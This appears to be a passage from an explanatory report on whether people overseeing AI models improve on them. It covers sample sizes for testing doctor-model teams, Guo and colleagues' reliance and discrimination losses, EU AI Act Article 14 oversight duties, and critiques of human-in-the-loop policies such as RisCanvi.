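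The doctors who accept 70% of a model's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice go against the model in 12 of every 100 cases. They are wrong in six of these and right in six, so they are only as accurate as the model. If a team also goes against the model in 12% of cases but is 3 percentage points more accurate, then in 1,000 cases only the team would be right in about 75 and only the model in about 45, a difference of 30. Even if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11, the square root of 120.

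By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For that, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference. Write q for the share of cases in which exactly one of the two is right, and d for the difference in accuracy. The number of cases needed is then roughly

n = 2.8² × q / d².

With q at 12% and d at 3%, n is about 1,050.

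| Share of cases in which only one is right | Cases to detect 3 points | Cases to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 23,500 |

If the team and the model worked on different cases, with accuracies of 83% and 80%, the test would need about 2,600 cases for each.

These figures are minimums because they treat every judgment as independent. If 20 doctors judge 50 cases each and 2% of the variation in the results comes from differences between doctors, the test needs almost twice as many judgments. Asking more doctors about the same few cases, as some of the diagnosis trials did, still leaves the result dependent on which cases the researchers chose.

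When a condition is rare, a test must include many patients to get enough who have it. In MASAI's control group, screening or later diagnosis found about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, with q at 12%, a test of whether a team detects 3 percentage points more of the cancers than a model does would need about 155,000 women. Most hospitals can't run such a test alone and would have to pool their records.

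### Information that was missing and information that was misused

A team may fall short because its members lacked the information to know when to doubt the model, or because they had it and used it badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes by comparing people with a hypothetical rational user who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This user sees the same case and both answers, and knows how often each tends to be right in such circumstances.

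In the earlier example, the doctors are right in 70 of 100 cases and the model is right in 80. Both are right in 60 cases and they disagree on 30, so choosing correctly every time would give 90 right answers. Suppose the X-rays are clear in 18 of the disagreements, and the model is right in 16 of those. In the other 12, the X-rays are blurred and the doctors are right in eight. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, a rational user follows the model on the clear X-rays and the doctors on the blurred ones, and gets 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 right.

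The baseline is the 80 cases that the better of the two gets right alone, so the available gain is four cases, not ten. The six cases between 84 and 90 are lost to missing information, because nobody could have known which answer to choose. Any shortfall below 84 comes from misusing information. Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and "discrimination loss" from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two losses, they calculate how well a rational user would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the real people did.

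| Team | Disagreements in which it follows the model | Team's score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% of good advice and 40% of bad | 60% | 80 | 84 | 0 | 4 |
| Accepts 90% of all advice | 90% | 79 | 81 | 3 | 2 |

The losses here are in cases per 100, whereas Guo and colleagues divide them by the available gain. The two teams score almost the same but need different help. The first team already follows the model as often as it should, so telling it to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not help. It needs to learn that the model fails on blurred X-rays. The second team mostly needs to follow the model less often.

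Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They confirmed the original finding that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even a rational user would have barely beaten the AI alone, so the participants' failure to achieve complementarity is weak evidence of how well they used it.

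The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues tested the rational user on the same answers it had learned from. If each review appears only once, such a user in effect knows the correct answer for it, and the benchmark rises towards the 90 in the example. A shortfall caused by missing information then looks as if people misused the information they had. Guo and colleagues also tried a more cautious method that groups similar cases, and report that it confirmed their conclusions. A hospital that wants to know how much of its team's shortfall it can fix should use the figure from the cautious method.

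### Legal duties to keep a person involved

The law sometimes requires particular arrangements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse any particular output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Both check an answer the AI has already given, so they may be less independent than the people in the tie-breaking rule.

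These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

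Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that people using the system decide better than the system alone, or better than people without it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since even trained doctors in the Lahore trial did worse with flawed suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

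Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing an algorithm when it fails. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

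RisCanvi predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Its users only confirm or change its rating and never record a judgment of their own, so the records can't show whether their oversight achieves anything. Users agree with the rating 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of the people RisCanvi flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). These figures don't prove that staff approve the ratings without thinking, because a group in which 18% reoffend may still be riskier than average, and most of the ratings may be sensible.

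Accountability and appeal are two reasons to keep a person involved even if average accuracy falls slightly. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision and hold the doctor responsible for it, and the law still leaves doctors room to disagree with an AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that an AI's higher average accuracy alone doesn't create a legal duty to follow it. Someone who has lost a loan or a job because of a score may know a fact that the model lacks, and needs a way to tell a person who can change the decision. Appeals can bring in such facts without asking staff to second-guess every score, though they help only those who know how to appeal.

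The third reason is that an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases in a normal month, and a person who checks its answers lowers this to 89%. In a month with a data fault, the model alone is right in 50% of cases, and the person raises this to 70%. Checking loses one point in each normal month and gains 20 in each month with a fault, so it raises average accuracy only if faults occur in more than about one month in 21. If faults are rarer, the case for checking depends on the mistakes made during a fault being worse than ordinary ones, perhaps because they all affect the same families or go unnoticed for years.

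A person with no independent source of information is unlikely to be much of a safeguard against a model's errors. Because the hotline workers in Allegheny County had their own access to the facts, they caught many of the scores that were too low. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the few facts that the model had used, and they corrected its worst errors least. Automatic checks on the data could have caught the zeros in Allegheny County sooner, but only if someone had thought to look for them.
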